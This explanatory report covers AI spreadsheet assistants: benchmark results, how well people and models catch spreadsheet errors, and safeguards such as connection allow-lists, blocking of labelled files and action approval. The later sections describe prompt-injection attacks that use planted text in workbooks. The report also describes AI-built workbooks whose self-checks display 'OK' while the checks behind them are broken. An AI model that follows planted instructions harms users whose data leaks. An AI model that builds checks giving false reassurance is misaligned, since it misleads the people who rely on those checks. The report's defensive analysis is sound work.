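*SpreadsheetBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues) uses short questions from Excel forums, while *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) covers longer jobs in business workbooks. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) contains questions about large existing files. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MBABench-2.0, in which models build financial workbooks from scratch.

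| Benchmark | Task | Needed for a pass | Best published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench, verified set (400 tasks) | Solve a forum user's problem by editing cells | The checked cells are right | 94.25% |
| SpreadsheetBench 2 (321 tasks) | Complete, repair or chart a business workbook | Every cell is right, or a chart meets most of a checklist | 34.89% |
| GDP.xlsx (70 tasks) | Answer a colleague's question in writing | The answer meets every criterion | 38.3% |
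| MBABench-2.0 (101 tasks) | Build a financial model | All results are right, with few breaches of other criteria | 16% |

### Short edits

A typical SpreadsheetBench question asks for a formula that extracts part of the text in each cell of a column. The 912 questions come with real users' files, many of them untidy. Each question has about three versions of its file, so a solution that happens to work on one version can fail on another.

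The models tested in *SpreadsheetBench* (2024) scored between 0.05 and 23.65 percent. By October 2025, Shortcut (2025), which sells a spreadsheet assistant, led with 59.25 percent, just ahead of Copilot's agent mode in Excel. Google later reported 70.48 percent for Gemini in Sheets and described this as near human expert ability. In June 2026, *WPS AI Excel Agent tops the SpreadsheetBench leaderboard, surpassing Microsoft and OpenAI* (2026) reported 73.46 percent for a Chinese office suite's assistant, the first score above that of human experts. If both reports used the same human score, it is between 70.48 and 73.46 percent.

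Experts missed more than a quarter of the forum questions, but this probably understates their skill at Excel, because forum users often describe a problem loosely and a reasonable solution can differ from the one in the answer file. In late 2025 the benchmark's makers released a verified set of 400 tasks, after experts had removed the most ambiguous questions and some very simple ones. Sigurðarson (2026), in *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without*, reported 91.25 percent on this set with Claude Sonnet 5. GPT for Work's *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%* put the leader, a product from DealGlass, at 94.25 percent. These companies all have products to sell, but the scores agree closely enough to show that AI assistants can now do most short, clearly described edits.

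AI assistants can fail a spreadsheet task that they complete correctly on another attempt. Sigurðarson's company, GRID, ran the same assistant five times on 100 tasks, with settings meant to remove randomness, and the assistant passed 12 of the tasks in some runs but failed them in others. A typical run failed 35 to 45 of the 400 verified tasks, but only 14 tasks failed in all seven recent runs with Claude Sonnet 5, so most failures were on tasks that the assistant could do on another attempt. Someone at work usually asks once and has no answer file to check the result against, so they can't tell whether that attempt failed.

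### Whole workbooks

For SpreadsheetBench 2, financial experts built complete workbooks from company reports and other business data. They then created tasks by removing sections, planting errors or asking for charts. The average workbook has 11.8 sheets, and the average task requires changes to 593.5 cells. Two other experts solved each task. When their solutions differed from the answer file, the team revised the task until the answers agreed, so this process did not produce a human score.

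Claude Opus 4.6 did best overall, passing 112 of the 321 tasks. The benchmark also measures the share of required cell changes that the model gets right.

| Task type | Tasks | Target cells right | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in a template | 97 | 91.97% | 52.58% |
| Complete a financial model | 100 | 89.69% | 34% |
| Find and repair errors | 100 | 50.38% | 12% |
| Make a chart | 24 | Not measured | 62.5% |

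In the financial models, almost 90 percent of target cells were right, but only 34 percent of tasks passed. The errors were concentrated in the 66 workbooks that failed, where about 84 percent of target cells were right on average. If the errors had been spread evenly and independently, practically no task would have passed, because the average model had 1,164.5 target cells. A user who received one of the failed workbooks could easily have more than a hundred wrong cells.

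Many of the 10 percent of target cells that were wrong probably contained correct formulas. The benchmark compares calculated values, so one wrong formula near the start of a model also makes every cell that depends on it wrong. The 10 percent figure therefore can't be compared with Panko's laboratory rate of 3.9 percent, which leaves out these errors.

In one failed task, Claude had to fill six groups of empty cells in a model of a bank. It wrote formulas that would have been correct in a textbook, such as equity divided by the number of shares, but they referred to the wrong rows of the workbook. Only 4.1 percent of the target cells were right. The researchers used an AI program to sort Claude's failures by cause, and the most common causes were inspecting too little of the workbook and changing the wrong cells.

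Repairing errors was the hardest kind of task because the models were not told what was wrong or where. They did worst on cells that displayed an error message, and the best model corrected only about 22 percent of them. These cells are easy to find, but the error often comes from a broken reference on another sheet.

These scores are out of date. Ma and colleagues' website lists only eight results for SpreadsheetBench 2, all dated 26 March 2026, and Sigurðarson wrote in July that nobody outside the research team had seriously attempted it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ranked third on that list, scored 10.3 percent on GDP.xlsx, while Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon scored 38.3 percent. Current models would probably do much better on SpreadsheetBench 2 as well.

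### Questions about an existing workbook

GDP.xlsx is a benchmark from the data company Surge AI. Professionals in 13 fields wrote 70 requests of the kind they would send to a colleague, each with a workbook or CSV file. The files contain 2.18 million filled cells in total. Most requests do not say where to look, and 58 of the 70 never use the word "tab" or "sheet". The model has up to an hour to search the file and replies in writing. Another AI model marks the reply against a list of yes-or-no criteria, 791 across all the tasks.

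Garre and colleagues ranked models by strict pass rate, the share of attempts that meet every criterion. They tested 20 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, with five attempts per task. Gemini 4 Argon scored 38.3 percent, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 30.3 percent and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 29.1 percent. The median was 19.3 percent. With only 70 tasks, the standard error of the top score could be as large as 5.8 points, so the order of the leading models is uncertain. Gemini was still first on the *DAYJOB* page of Surge AI's leaderboards.

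Each author began with a workflow in which AI models had failed them, so the benchmark contains an unusual number of requests that are hard for models. An ordinary week of questions from the same professionals would probably produce higher scores. The benchmark is better suited to comparing models and studying their mistakes than to predicting how often an office worker will get a wrong answer.

In one task, the user wanted a table of tenancies whose rent might soon change, either because a discount was ending or because the tenant could end the lease early. Muse Spark 1.3 listed six tenancies, all correct, but missed the other three, which qualified only because of the tenant's right to leave. The workbook recorded those rights on a separate tab. A filter hid one of the three rows, so someone scrolling through the tab would have missed it too, although a program that reads the file directly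 can find it. The filter did not hide the other two, so the model probably failed to check that tab against the request.

GPT-6 Astra made a similar mistake with a medical data dictionary. It gave three of the eight codes for housebound patients, with the right value for each. In another task it recommended two products as ready, but a tab it had overlooked showed that only one had clearance. It also said that the workbook did not contain the missing information.

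People in the laboratory experiments also often left things out. A user who checks the six listed tenancies against the workbook will find them all correct, but cannot tell from the list that three others are missing.

### What 38.3 percent means for each criterion

A strict pass rate is hard on long answers. The 70 tasks have 791 criteria, or about 11 each. If a model meets each criterion with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of meeting all 11 is *p*^11, as in the calculation for formulas. A pass rate of 38.3 percent gives:

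*p*^11 = 0.383, so *p* = 0.383^(1/11) ≈ 0.92

Under these assumptions, a model that meets 92 percent of the criteria fails more than 60 percent of the tasks. The median pass rate of 19.3 percent would correspond to meeting about 86 percent of the criteria.

The criteria are not really independent, because a model that ignores one tab may fail several at once. The true average would be about 94 percent if every failed attempt missed only one criterion, but well below 92 percent if failed attempts missed many each.

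Comparing the remaining 8 percent with the human cell error rate of 1 to 2 percent does not show that people are several times more accurate, because the two figures count different things. One criterion can depend on thousands of cells, on a comment or on a picture, whereas a cell error rate counts single formulas, many of them simple sums. About a third of the criteria only forbid a particular mistake or apply only if the answer mentions a particular item, and even a blank reply meets nearly all of these. The human rate also comes from workbooks that nobody had chosen because people would find them difficult. A fair comparison would require giving the same 70 requests to professionals who did not write them, and Garre and colleagues report no such test.

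### Building a model from scratch

A financial model is a workbook that forecasts a company's accounts or estimates its value. The first version of *MBABench* (2026) tested whether AI could build one from instructions, and found that performance fell considerably on harder tasks. For the second version, finance experts wrote 101 new tasks. The longest would take an experienced person an estimated 33 hours. The AI receives the input figures, the instructions and a style guide like those that firms give their staff. It must design the workbook itself, whereas SpreadsheetBench 2 provides most of the structure.

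To pass, a workbook must have every requested result right and break no more than a few of the other 128 criteria. These include clear labels, stated units and a model that still works when someone changes the start date. GPT-6 Astra, working in OpenAI's programming tool Codex, had the highest pass rate, 16 percent. The true share of acceptable workbooks may be lower, because the AI judge missed about 11 percent of the violations that human experts found.

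Many workbooks failed on presentation or design even though their numbers were right. Poeltl and colleagues report that the best AI got all the numbers right in 59 percent of tasks of medium difficulty or above, and in 45 percent of those in the hardest group.

One task required a company's accounts for each of 3,653 days, a valuation, and answers to 130 questions. Only Claude Fable 5.1, working in Anthropic's Cowork product, answered all 130 correctly. It still failed the task because it had typed fixed dates into the workbook, which also broke when important inputs changed. The workbook would have been good enough for someone who needed one valuation on one date, but a company that planned to update it every quarter would have had to rebuild much of it.

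Poeltl and colleagues examined every attempt with a wrong result and assigned it a main cause.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread the instructions | 44% | Paid a full month's salary twice a month |
| Lacked professional judgement | 28% | Compared a profit that included other income with a budget that excluded it |
| Delivered a blank or broken workbook | 15% | Left every answer cell empty |
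| Built the model incorrectly | 11% | Included 45 loan payments instead of 46 |
| Did not question an implausible result | 2% | Let the share of customers using a product pass 100 percent |

The Claude and GPT models rarely delivered broken workbooks. Misreading and poor judgement caused 85 percent of their wrong results, compared with 52 percent for the weaker models. A stronger model's mistake is therefore more likely to be in a complete workbook with working formulas, and a reader who doesn't check that workbook against the original instructions has little reason to suspect a mistake.

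Some of the workbooks also contained checks that gave false reassurance. In one, GPT-6 Astra forecast a figure as the average of the past five years, then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which an average always does. In dozens of others, a summary cell could display "OK" while some of the checks behind it were broken. One such cell counted only checks marked "FAIL" and not those that had produced an error message.

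### Inside Excel and outside it

People can use the same model through an Excel panel, a chat website or a programming tool. The software around the model, which researchers call its harness, determines how the model reads the workbook and which tools it can use.

An assistant inside Excel has an advantage because Excel calculates each formula as soon as the assistant enters it. Outside Excel, models usually write the file with openpyxl, a programming library that can store formulas but not calculate them. Many harnesses add LibreOffice to do the calculation. GRID, Sigurðarson's company, reported in November 2026 that LibreOffice matched Excel on 87.4 percent of more than 100,000 test cases. GRID sells a competing calculation engine, and it built the test from unusual cases, so an ordinary budget should match far more often. But the company describes a more serious problem with what-if tables,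 which show how a result changes with, for example, the interest rate. If LibreOffice saves a workbook that contains one, Excel may have to repair the file and replace the table's formulas with fixed numbers. The table then still looks right, but its numbers no longer update when someone changes an input.

Despite this advantage, the assistants inside Excel have not scored better in tests. People gave the same instructions and files to four spreadsheet products, including Claude for Excel and ChatGPT for Excel, on 30 tasks from SpreadsheetBench 2. Claude for Excel scored highest, at 15.4 percent, and none of the four beat the models in the researchers' own harness. Thirty tasks are too few for a precise ranking, but the results show no sign of a large benefit from working inside Excel.

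In MBABench-2.0, a larger comparison, Claude Fable 5.1 had very different pass rates in Claude Code, a programming tool, and in Claude for Excel. The share of workbooks with the right numbers varied much less between the commercial products. The Excel add-ins did worse than the same makers' chat websites at producing workbooks that other people could check, often leaving out sources for assumptions and notes explaining formulas. Each product also gives its model hidden instructions, so these results describe the products as sold and don't isolate the effect of Excel.

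An experiment in SpreadsheetBench 2 similarly found that changing the harness mostly affected whether the model, GLM-5, completed whole tasks correctly. The share of target cells it got right across 50 tasks varied by only about 4 points between the four harnesses, but the share of tasks it passed ranged from 8.66 to 15.45 percent.

### How people do on the same work

Poeltl and colleagues chose not to measure a human pass rate. They argued that it would depend on the modellers' experience, the time they had and whether a colleague reviewed their work, so no single figure would be a stable reference. These are good reasons to publish several figures instead of one. Without any human pass rates, a pass rate of 16 percent shows that AI falls short of the experts' standard, but not whether it does worse than the person who would otherwise do the job.

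In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 55 people and 24 AI agents under the same rules. In their benchmark, GAUGE, each participant receives three years of a company's accounts and builds a full forecast and valuation. The scale runs to 100, and a score below 60 means the work lacks something a professional would need to include.

| Participant | Score |
|---|---|
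| Senior analysts (average) | 88.3 |
| Junior analysts (average) | 66.0 |
| Claude Fable 5, the best AI | 53.4 |
| Finance students (average) | 43.2 |

Claude Fable 5 scored below all 12 senior analysts and 15 of the 18 juniors. This is the clearest available comparison between AI and people on spreadsheet work, though it covers only one demanding kind. The agents had a limit of 30 minutes and 50 steps, and any run that produced no valid workbook scored zero, so a longer limit might have raised their scores. Anthropic has since released newer models.

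Every AI agent did better at construction, such as making the balance sheet balance, than at financial judgement, such as choosing a plausible growth rate. The median gap was 26 points, compared with 3.6 for senior analysts. MBABench-2.0 found a similar weakness in its strongest models.

Lu and colleagues also compared models that different professionals had built for the same company. When they used one analyst's workbook as the answer key for another's, typically only a third of the figures agreed within the usual tolerances. In 14 comparisons of share prices based on the same year's accounts, no pair agreed to within 10 percent. Marking valuations against one expert's answer would therefore fail most experts. The problem is smaller for SpreadsheetBench 2 and MBABench-2.0, which supply the assumptions and are designed to have one right answer. Even so, some of what Poeltl and colleagues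 classed as poor judgement may be closer to professional disagreement.

### Excel's COPILOT function

Excel's COPILOT function, which called a language model from inside a cell, lasted about a year. Microsoft introduced it to testers in August 2025. A user could, for example, have it label each customer comment in a column as positive or negative.

Microsoft warned against using Excel's COPILOT function for "any task requiring accuracy or reproducibility", according to ITPro's *Microsoft touts new Copilot features in Excel*. On its support page, the company recommended ordinary formulas for arithmetic and advised against using the function for financial reports or legal documents.

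Most formulas, such as a sum, give the same result each time Excel calculates them from the same data. Microsoft warned that results from the COPILOT function might not be reproducible, because they could change on recalculation or when the company replaced the model behind it. Suppose a shop uses the function to label 500 comments and counts the complaints. The count might be 61 on Monday and 64 on Tuesday, with no new comments or edits to the workbook, so a colleague could not reproduce Monday's figure. Microsoft suggested that users replace the formulas with their results once they were satisfied. That kept the labels fixed, but they no longer updated.

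Microsoft's *Frontier =COPILOT function in Excel will no longer be available* (2026) told administrators on 13 August 2026 that the function would end on 14 September. Windows Central's *Microsoft is ditching the COPILOT function in Excel before it even launches* pointed out that it had never left testing. TechRadar's *Microsoft is dropping its Excel Copilot function after only a year* reported that Microsoft had planned a full launch for January 2027, but that other tools had overtaken the function. Microsoft directed users to the Copilot panel, which can do many of the same jobs. No public evidence shows that inaccurate results led to the withdrawal.

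Workbooks that used the function still contain its last results. According to Microsoft's *COPILOT Function*, when one of those cells recalculates, Excel no longer recognises the function and displays a #NAME? error. The shop's old report may therefore look normal until someone corrects a spelling mistake in a comment, which replaces that comment's label with the error. The count of complaints could then fall by one without showing an error, because a formula that counts cells with a particular label skips those that contain errors.

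## Can people or AI catch the mistakes an assistant makes?

When an assistant builds a workbook, the person who asked for it has to review formulas instead of writing them. People are much better at writing formulas than at reviewing them. They get 95 to 99 percent of spreadsheet cells right as they enter them, according to Panko. But in nine experiments, more than 1,000 participants found an average of only 60 percent of the errors in finished spreadsheets.

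### How well people review

In most of these experiments, researchers plant errors in a spreadsheet, which they call seeding, and ask people to find them. The results depend heavily on the kind of error. In 2004 Warren Anderson gave a spreadsheet with 15 seeded errors to 65 people, who had almost seven years' experience on average, and ran 11 checking programs on the same spreadsheet. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* reports the detection rates, including these:

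| Error | People | Checking programs |
|---|---|---|
| Formula leaves out a variable | 58% | 18% |
| Formula covers the wrong range | 57% | 9% |
| Formula adds the wrong cell | 42% | 55% |
| Typing mistake in the data | 32% | 0% |
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| Error in a lookup formula | 6% | 9% |
| Average of all 15 errors | 37% | 27% |

No participant found every error. Even the omitted variable, which people found most often, escaped 42 percent of them.

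According to Panko, reviewers catch close to 90 percent of mistakes only when these are typing or pointing errors in short formulas. They catch far fewer logic errors, errors in long formulas and omissions. Anderson's omitted variable was probably easier to catch than most omissions because reviewers could inspect the faulty formula. When an author leaves out a whole item, like the three tenancies missing from an AI model's list of six, the reviewer has no cell to look at.

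Researchers tend to seed errors that are easy to define, which could make reviewers look better than they are. Salvatore Aurigemma and Panko therefore had students review spreadsheets that still contained the mistakes other students had made while building them. The reviewers found 54 of the 97 errors (56 percent), close to the results with seeded errors.

Experience with spreadsheets doesn't seem to help much. In a 1993 experiment described in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007), experienced users found no more errors than inexperienced ones. Accountants found slightly more than business students.

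Adding a second and third reviewer helps. In one of Panko's experiments, individuals found 63 percent of the errors and teams of three found 83 percent, with the largest gains on the errors that were hardest to find. Three reviewers who each had an independent 63 percent chance of finding any given error would together find about 95 percent (1 − 0.37³). The real teams did worse, probably in part because people tend to miss the same difficult errors.

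At these rates, a single review rarely finds every error in a workbook. If a workbook contains five errors and the reviewer has a 60 percent chance of finding each, two errors remain on average, and the chance of finding all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent.

Careful review is also slow. Software companies have long had teams inspect programs line by line, at about 100 lines an hour and for no more than about an hour at a time, because people miss more when they go faster or get tired. Nobody has established the right pace for spreadsheets. At the software pace, a reviewer would need five one-hour sessions to check 500 different formulas, which an assistant can write in minutes. Panko's commercial spreadsheet inspections used teams of three to five people and took about 50 hours per person.

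### Why people check too little

People could make up for a low detection rate by checking more, but they rarely see the need. In *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, Panko (2008) describes showing one class the results of the experiment in which 86 percent of the people working alone had made an error. He then asked the students who had worked alone to raise a hand if they thought their spreadsheet was among the few correct ones, and well over half did.

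Professionals show similar confidence. In a 1987 experiment, nine highly experienced developers built 27 spreadsheets and on average rated themselves "quite confident". Seventeen of the spreadsheets had errors, and every developer made at least one error.

In a second experiment, Panko told some participants how many earlier participants had got the same tasks wrong. Of those he told, 25 percent built both of their spreadsheets correctly, compared with 7 percent of the others. The warning helped, but most people who received it still made an error.

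Research on experts suggests that regular, detailed feedback improves their judgement of their own accuracy. Expert bridge players, who analyse each hand afterwards, judge their chances well. Blackjack dealers see just as many hands but have no reason to analyse them, and they judge no better than anyone else. Most people who use a spreadsheet assistant are more like the dealers. Someone who has accepted 50 workbooks without noticing a problem may conclude that the assistant is reliable, even if nobody has checked any of them.

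### When a model wrote the formulas

The user's confidence in the assistant also matters. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot at least once a week, and collected 936 examples of how they had used AI at work. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking about its output, while those with more confidence in their own skills reported more, according to THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025).

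The survey measured how much thinking people said they had done, not whether they had caught any mistakes, and it covered many kinds of work besides spreadsheets. Trust may also not be the reason people check less. They may both trust AI more and check it less on tasks it does well, in which case checking less would be reasonable.

Microsoft Research also suggests, based on its survey work, that people may review AI output less critically when they consider a task low-stakes. This is a particular problem in spreadsheets, where someone's important task can depend on the results of another person's low-stakes one. For example, a user may barely glance at a list of staff hours that an AI has tidied, even though the payroll workbook will use it the following week.

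*TableTalk* (2025) observed twenty regular Excel users doing one 15-minute task with a new assistant, also called TableTalk, and one with the version of Excel Copilot then available. TableTalk builds a spreadsheet in stages and suggests the next step. Users spent almost two minutes less thinking about or checking suggestions with TableTalk than with Copilot. They did little testing or debugging, and left errors in formulas that the AI had written.

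Six other Excel users then compared the results and preferred the TableTalk spreadsheet in 42 of 60 comparisons. Of their comments on the TableTalk spreadsheets, 86 percent of those about polish were positive, but only half of those about correctness were. A polished spreadsheet would be risky if it discouraged checking, but the experiment is only weak evidence that this happens, because nobody had time to finish the tasks and participants may have planned to test their work at the end.

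### Tools that help people check

*Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023) argues that people need help with this kind of review. The paper uses "co-audit" to mean checking AI output with a tool, which may or may not use AI itself. It describes two prototypes that Microsoft Research built for spreadsheets.

One prototype translates the code a model has written into plain-language steps. If a user asks for average monthly sales, the tool might show that the code will create a new column and divide sales by 12. If the figures cover only nine months, the user can see the mistake without reading code and correct the step in ordinary language.

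The other prototype, ColDeco, splits a long calculation into intermediate columns and groups rows that the program treats the same way. In one example, a program was supposed to produce people's initials but returned nothing for some rows. ColDeco put those rows in a separate group, so the user could find them without scrolling through the whole table.

Both tools give the reviewer less to read and make it easier to compare what the user wanted with what the program does. Gordon and colleagues do not report how many more errors people found with them. They also warn that users could trust a co-audit tool too much, or ignore it if it demands too much attention.

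In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) tested Pista, a more recent tool of this kind. Pista is an Excel assistant that stops whenever it changes data or a calculation, or makes a decision that affects later steps. It explains what it did, shows the formula and the cells the formula uses, and lets the user ask a question or correct just that step. Sixteen people did one task with Pista and another with a version without these features, which made all its changes at once and then summarised them.

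With Pista, people explained more fully what the assistant had done and noticed 2.12 problems per session, compared with 1.75 without it. But they met 53 percent of the task's requirements with Pista and 50 percent without it, which is little sign that the finished spreadsheets were more accurate. A study of 16 people could easily miss a moderate benefit. Sabouri and colleagues do not report how many problems there were to find, so the detection rate is unknown.

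Participants nevertheless trusted Pista more. One said they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking because of this trust. Only 6 of the 16 used the display of formulas and source cells, the feature most useful for finding a wrong formula. If a tool raises trust without raising accuracy, people could accept more errors. Sabouri and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which interfaces that forced people to think reduced their overreliance on AI. But people preferred the less demanding interfaces, with which they performed worse.

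### The same mistake in every row

Thorne and Collins argue that AI may change the pattern of errors as well as their number. An assistant may make fewer small slips, such as mistyped syntax, but a wrong formula it generates may introduce errors everywhere the workbook uses it. They do not measure this effect.

People also repeat their errors when they copy formulas. In the Dartmouth audit, each mistake affected about 10 cells on average. An assistant could repeat a mistake in many more cells, but that might make it easier to find. Suppose a column contains 1,000 formulas and a reviewer recalculates 20 randomly chosen rows by hand. If 10 scattered formulas are wrong, the chance of checking at least one of them is about 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18 percent. If all 1,000 are wrong, any row will reveal the error. A mistake in every row is also more likely to make the total implausible.

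This advantage disappears if the reviewer relies on software that looks for cells that break a pattern, because a column with the same mistake in every row doesn't break one. Recalculating a row also helps only if the reviewer knows what the formula should do. In MBABench-2.0, some AI agents wrote formulas that paid staff a full month's salary twice a month. A reviewer who checked such a formula only against its column heading might accept it, but would see the mistake after going back to the instructions.

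The same mistake repeated across workbooks could do more harm, because people often check a result by having someone else work it out separately. Poeltl and colleagues report that one question in MBABench-2.0 asked about the cash a company had raised from shareholders. The correct answer was 26.4 million, but seven agents misread the question and gave the total balance of 933.6 million. A user who asked two of those agents would have received the same wrong answer twice, and might have taken this as confirmation.

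That is a single question, and human analysts might have misread it too. GRID's tests also point the other way, since the same assistant often failed a task in one run and passed it in another. Neither the benchmarks nor Thorne and Collins show how often an assistant repeats one error across a workbook, or whether it does so more often than people.

Thorne and Collins are also concerned that users will rely on formulas nobody has understood. They describe a spreadsheet that gave the positions of the starting barriers for the Hobart Cup, a 2,400-metre horse race. Experienced staff knew that its figures needed a correction, but nobody had written this down. After those staff left, the 2026 race was about 37 metres too short. When an AI builds a workbook, there may never be anyone who knows that its figures need correcting.

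People have difficulty with spreadsheets that someone else built. In a preliminary study for *TableTalk*, four of seven people finished a task within 15 minutes when they started from a blank workbook, but only one did when starting from a ready-made template. With the template, they spent about four extra minutes working out what was in it. Someone whose assistant builds a workbook is therefore in much the same position as someone who inherits a colleague's file, except that they have to ask the assistant, not a colleague, to explain it. Pista's results suggest that explanations improve understanding, but the assistant's explanation may contain the same misreading as its formulas.

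### AI as the checker

Programs that check spreadsheets are older than language models, and tests of them show how misleading results on seeded errors can be. In a 2001 test on a company's spreadsheet with 17 seeded errors, the best program scored 84 percent. But when Aurigemma and Panko tried Excel's error checker and a commercial program on the students' natural errors, they found both "almost useless".

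Language models can look for a wider range of mistakes because they can also read labels and instructions. Thorne (2025), in *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, tested this with a set of tasks called FLARE. Two of the tasks used deliberately planted errors, and one of these was a simple profit-and-loss sheet for a computer chip factory, with 12 errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12, GPT-4.5 found 11, Copilot found 4 and GPT-4o mini found 2. The median for the 20 models was 9, or 75 percent.

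That is higher than the average of 60 percent for people, but the people in those experiments inspected different spreadsheets, and many of the errors in the chip factory spreadsheet were meant to be obvious. The stronger models were good at finding wrong references in formulas, but many models missed mistakes that a person might notice at a glance, such as a unit price of 50 that should have been 500. Thorne also did not report false alarms, and a model that flags half the sheet would find many errors without saving the reviewer much time.

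The other task was much harder. Its formulas for classifying triangles contained four logic errors, and a model earned one point for detecting each error and another for fixing it. The best score was 3 out of 8, and several models scored zero. No model noticed that the formula for the shortest side returned the wrong side.

Newer models would probably do much better on both tasks, but the more recent results are mixed, and none measures quite the same ability. In SpreadsheetBench 2, the best model passed only 12 percent of the debugging tasks, which required repairing the errors as well as finding them.

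Poeltl and colleagues report a better result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which they used to judge workbooks in MBABench-2.0. They first tested it on 109 criteria, such as clear row labels, by planting one violation of each in a correct workbook. The judge missed 3.4 percent of the planted violations and about 11 percent of those in real AI-built workbooks, so planted errors were again easier to catch. It wrongly flagged 1.8 percent of the criteria that the real workbooks met.

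A model can therefore check a workbook quite reliably against a detailed list. But an ordinary program compared the main results with an answer key, so the judge did not have to work out whether they were right. Someone who needs a new financial model does not have an answer key to check it against.

Poeltl and colleagues found no sign that models are too lenient when they check their own work, a concern that might lead a user to ask a different model. Workbooks by GPT-6 Astra outscored those by Claude Fable 5.1 by 11.3 points when a GPT model was the judge and by 11.6 points when Fable was. This does not show that different models notice different errors. If two models misread an instruction in the same way, the second will approve the first one's mistake.

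Gordon and colleagues advise against relying on a language model alone to check its own output. In their example, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had cited were real. ChatGPT replied that they were, although it had made them up, and a judge later fined the lawyer.

In a spreadsheet, an assistant can reassure the user with a formula. Modellers often include checks in a workbook, such as whether the balance sheet balances, and a summary cell that shows whether all the checks have passed. In MBABench-2.0, the model Grok 4.6 wrote a summary cell that displayed "OK" if none of the cells in a block of 24 contained the word "FAIL", so it ignored checks that were broken.

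A check can break if, for example, it tries to subtract text from a number. Excel then displays an error such as #VALUE! instead of a pass or a fail. The summary displays "OK" with 23 passes and one broken check, and would do the same if all 24 checks were broken. A safer summary would count the passes and display "OK" only if all 24 checks passed.

A person could easily make this mistake too, and reviewers might not notice it. Anderson's experiment included two errors involving the same counting function, and 51 percent of people found one but only 8 percent found the other. The mistake is more damaging than most because a busy reviewer may read only the summary cell.

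A working check can still miss an assistant's mistake if it uses the same wrong figures. If an assistant pays everyone double, the payroll total will still equal the sum of the payments, so a check that compares the two will pass. To catch the error, somebody has to compare the total with a figure from elsewhere, such as the staff contracts. Thorne and Collins describe how Crypto.com, a cryptocurrency company, paid out A$10.5 million by mistake and didn't notice for seven months because nobody had compared the payment with the intended refund.

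## Which safeguards work when an AI assistant edits the workbook?

The safeguards with the strongest guarantees limit what a workbook or an assistant can do, so they don't depend on a reviewer catching errors or a model ignoring planted instructions. Reviewers miss about 40 percent of spreadsheet errors, and a model that ignores a planted instruction on one attempt may follow it on the next. But these safeguards also block useful work, and most of them don't prevent or detect wrong figures, which need a different kind of check.

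| Safeguard | What it guarantees | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of allowed web addresses | Formulas and scripts contact only those addresses | Somebody has to maintain the list | Google's documentation |
| Blocking assistants from labelled files | The assistant does not process those files | No AI help with them | Makers' documentation |
| No outgoing requests after the assistant reads untrusted data | Planted text causes no extra leak, under strict assumptions | No web lookups or messages until a new session | Formal proof |
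| Training the model to resist planted text | Nothing | Little for the user | Tests on known attacks |
| Approval of the exact action | Only the approved action happens | The user's attention | Formal proof for a simple case |
| Reconciliation | The total matches an independent source | Somebody has to obtain that source | Records of past failures |

### Blocking outside connections

By default, functions and scripts in Google Sheets can exchange data with any web address. An administrator can instead allow only listed addresses, according to Google's *Allow only certain external connections for Apps Script and Sheets*. Google (2024) announced this control together with logs of the addresses that users' spreadsheets contact, so an administrator can see which connections people need before blocking the rest.

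The block applies to the function or script, so it should work whether a person, Gemini or another assistant wrote it. It would also stop an ordinary planted formula from contacting an attacker's server. But only some of Google's paid editions include the feature, and it restricts nothing until an administrator creates a list. Microsoft's 2016 macro setting also had no effect until an administrator turned it on.

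OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a broader restriction, an optional setting that limits ChatGPT's web browsing to stored copies of pages, stops it from retrieving pictures from the web, and turns off its agent mode. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* calls this restriction deterministic, meaning the tools stay off whatever the model decides.

The description of Lockdown Mode does not mention the spreadsheet add-ins. The mode excludes Codex, whose network access stays the same, and customers can use Codex to edit an open Excel workbook through the ChatGPT add-in. A company should therefore not assume that Lockdown Mode covers its spreadsheets. OpenAI also warns that instructions hidden in an uploaded file could still make an answer wrong.

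### Keeping confidential and untrusted data apart

PromptArmor's attacks worked because a stranger's text and a confidential model were in the same workbook. A company can prevent such attacks by not letting the assistant open confidential files, or by keeping strangers' text out of them.

Many organisations attach sensitivity labels, such as "Confidential", to their files, and administrators can block Copilot from processing files with these labels. Microsoft announced in *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) that, from mid-April, the block would cover labelled files in every storage location, including the user's own computer. A separate setting keeps a labelled Excel file from all of Microsoft's online features that analyse content. Administrators can switch it on only through PowerShell, a command-line tool, according to Office 365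 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026).

Anthropic offers a similar block to customers on its Enterprise plans. With the block on, Claude also will not work with a workbook if it cannot read the label. That is the safer default, but it does not protect a confidential file that has no label or the wrong one. Blocking by label also prevents a finance team from using AI on the files where it may most want help.

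Keeping strangers' text out is more work for the user. An analyst who needs growth statistics from a website, for example, can tidy the table in a separate workbook that contains nothing confidential, then copy only the numbers and dates into the financial model. Numbers and dates cannot contain planted instructions for the assistant to follow.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives this approach a formal basis. If nothing that reaches the model can act as an instruction, an assistant under attack takes exactly the steps it would have taken without the attack. One way to meet this condition is to accept only values of a fixed type. The analyst then loses any notes and comments in the table, and a false number can still get through.

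Companies can also limit what else the assistant can reach. In June 2026, Anthropic told customers that Claude for Excel could access only the open workbook. By December, one conversation could span a workbook, a presentation, a document and an inbox, and users could connect outside data services. OpenAI lets administrators decide who can use its spreadsheet add-ins and, where supported, which other apps the add-ins can connect to.

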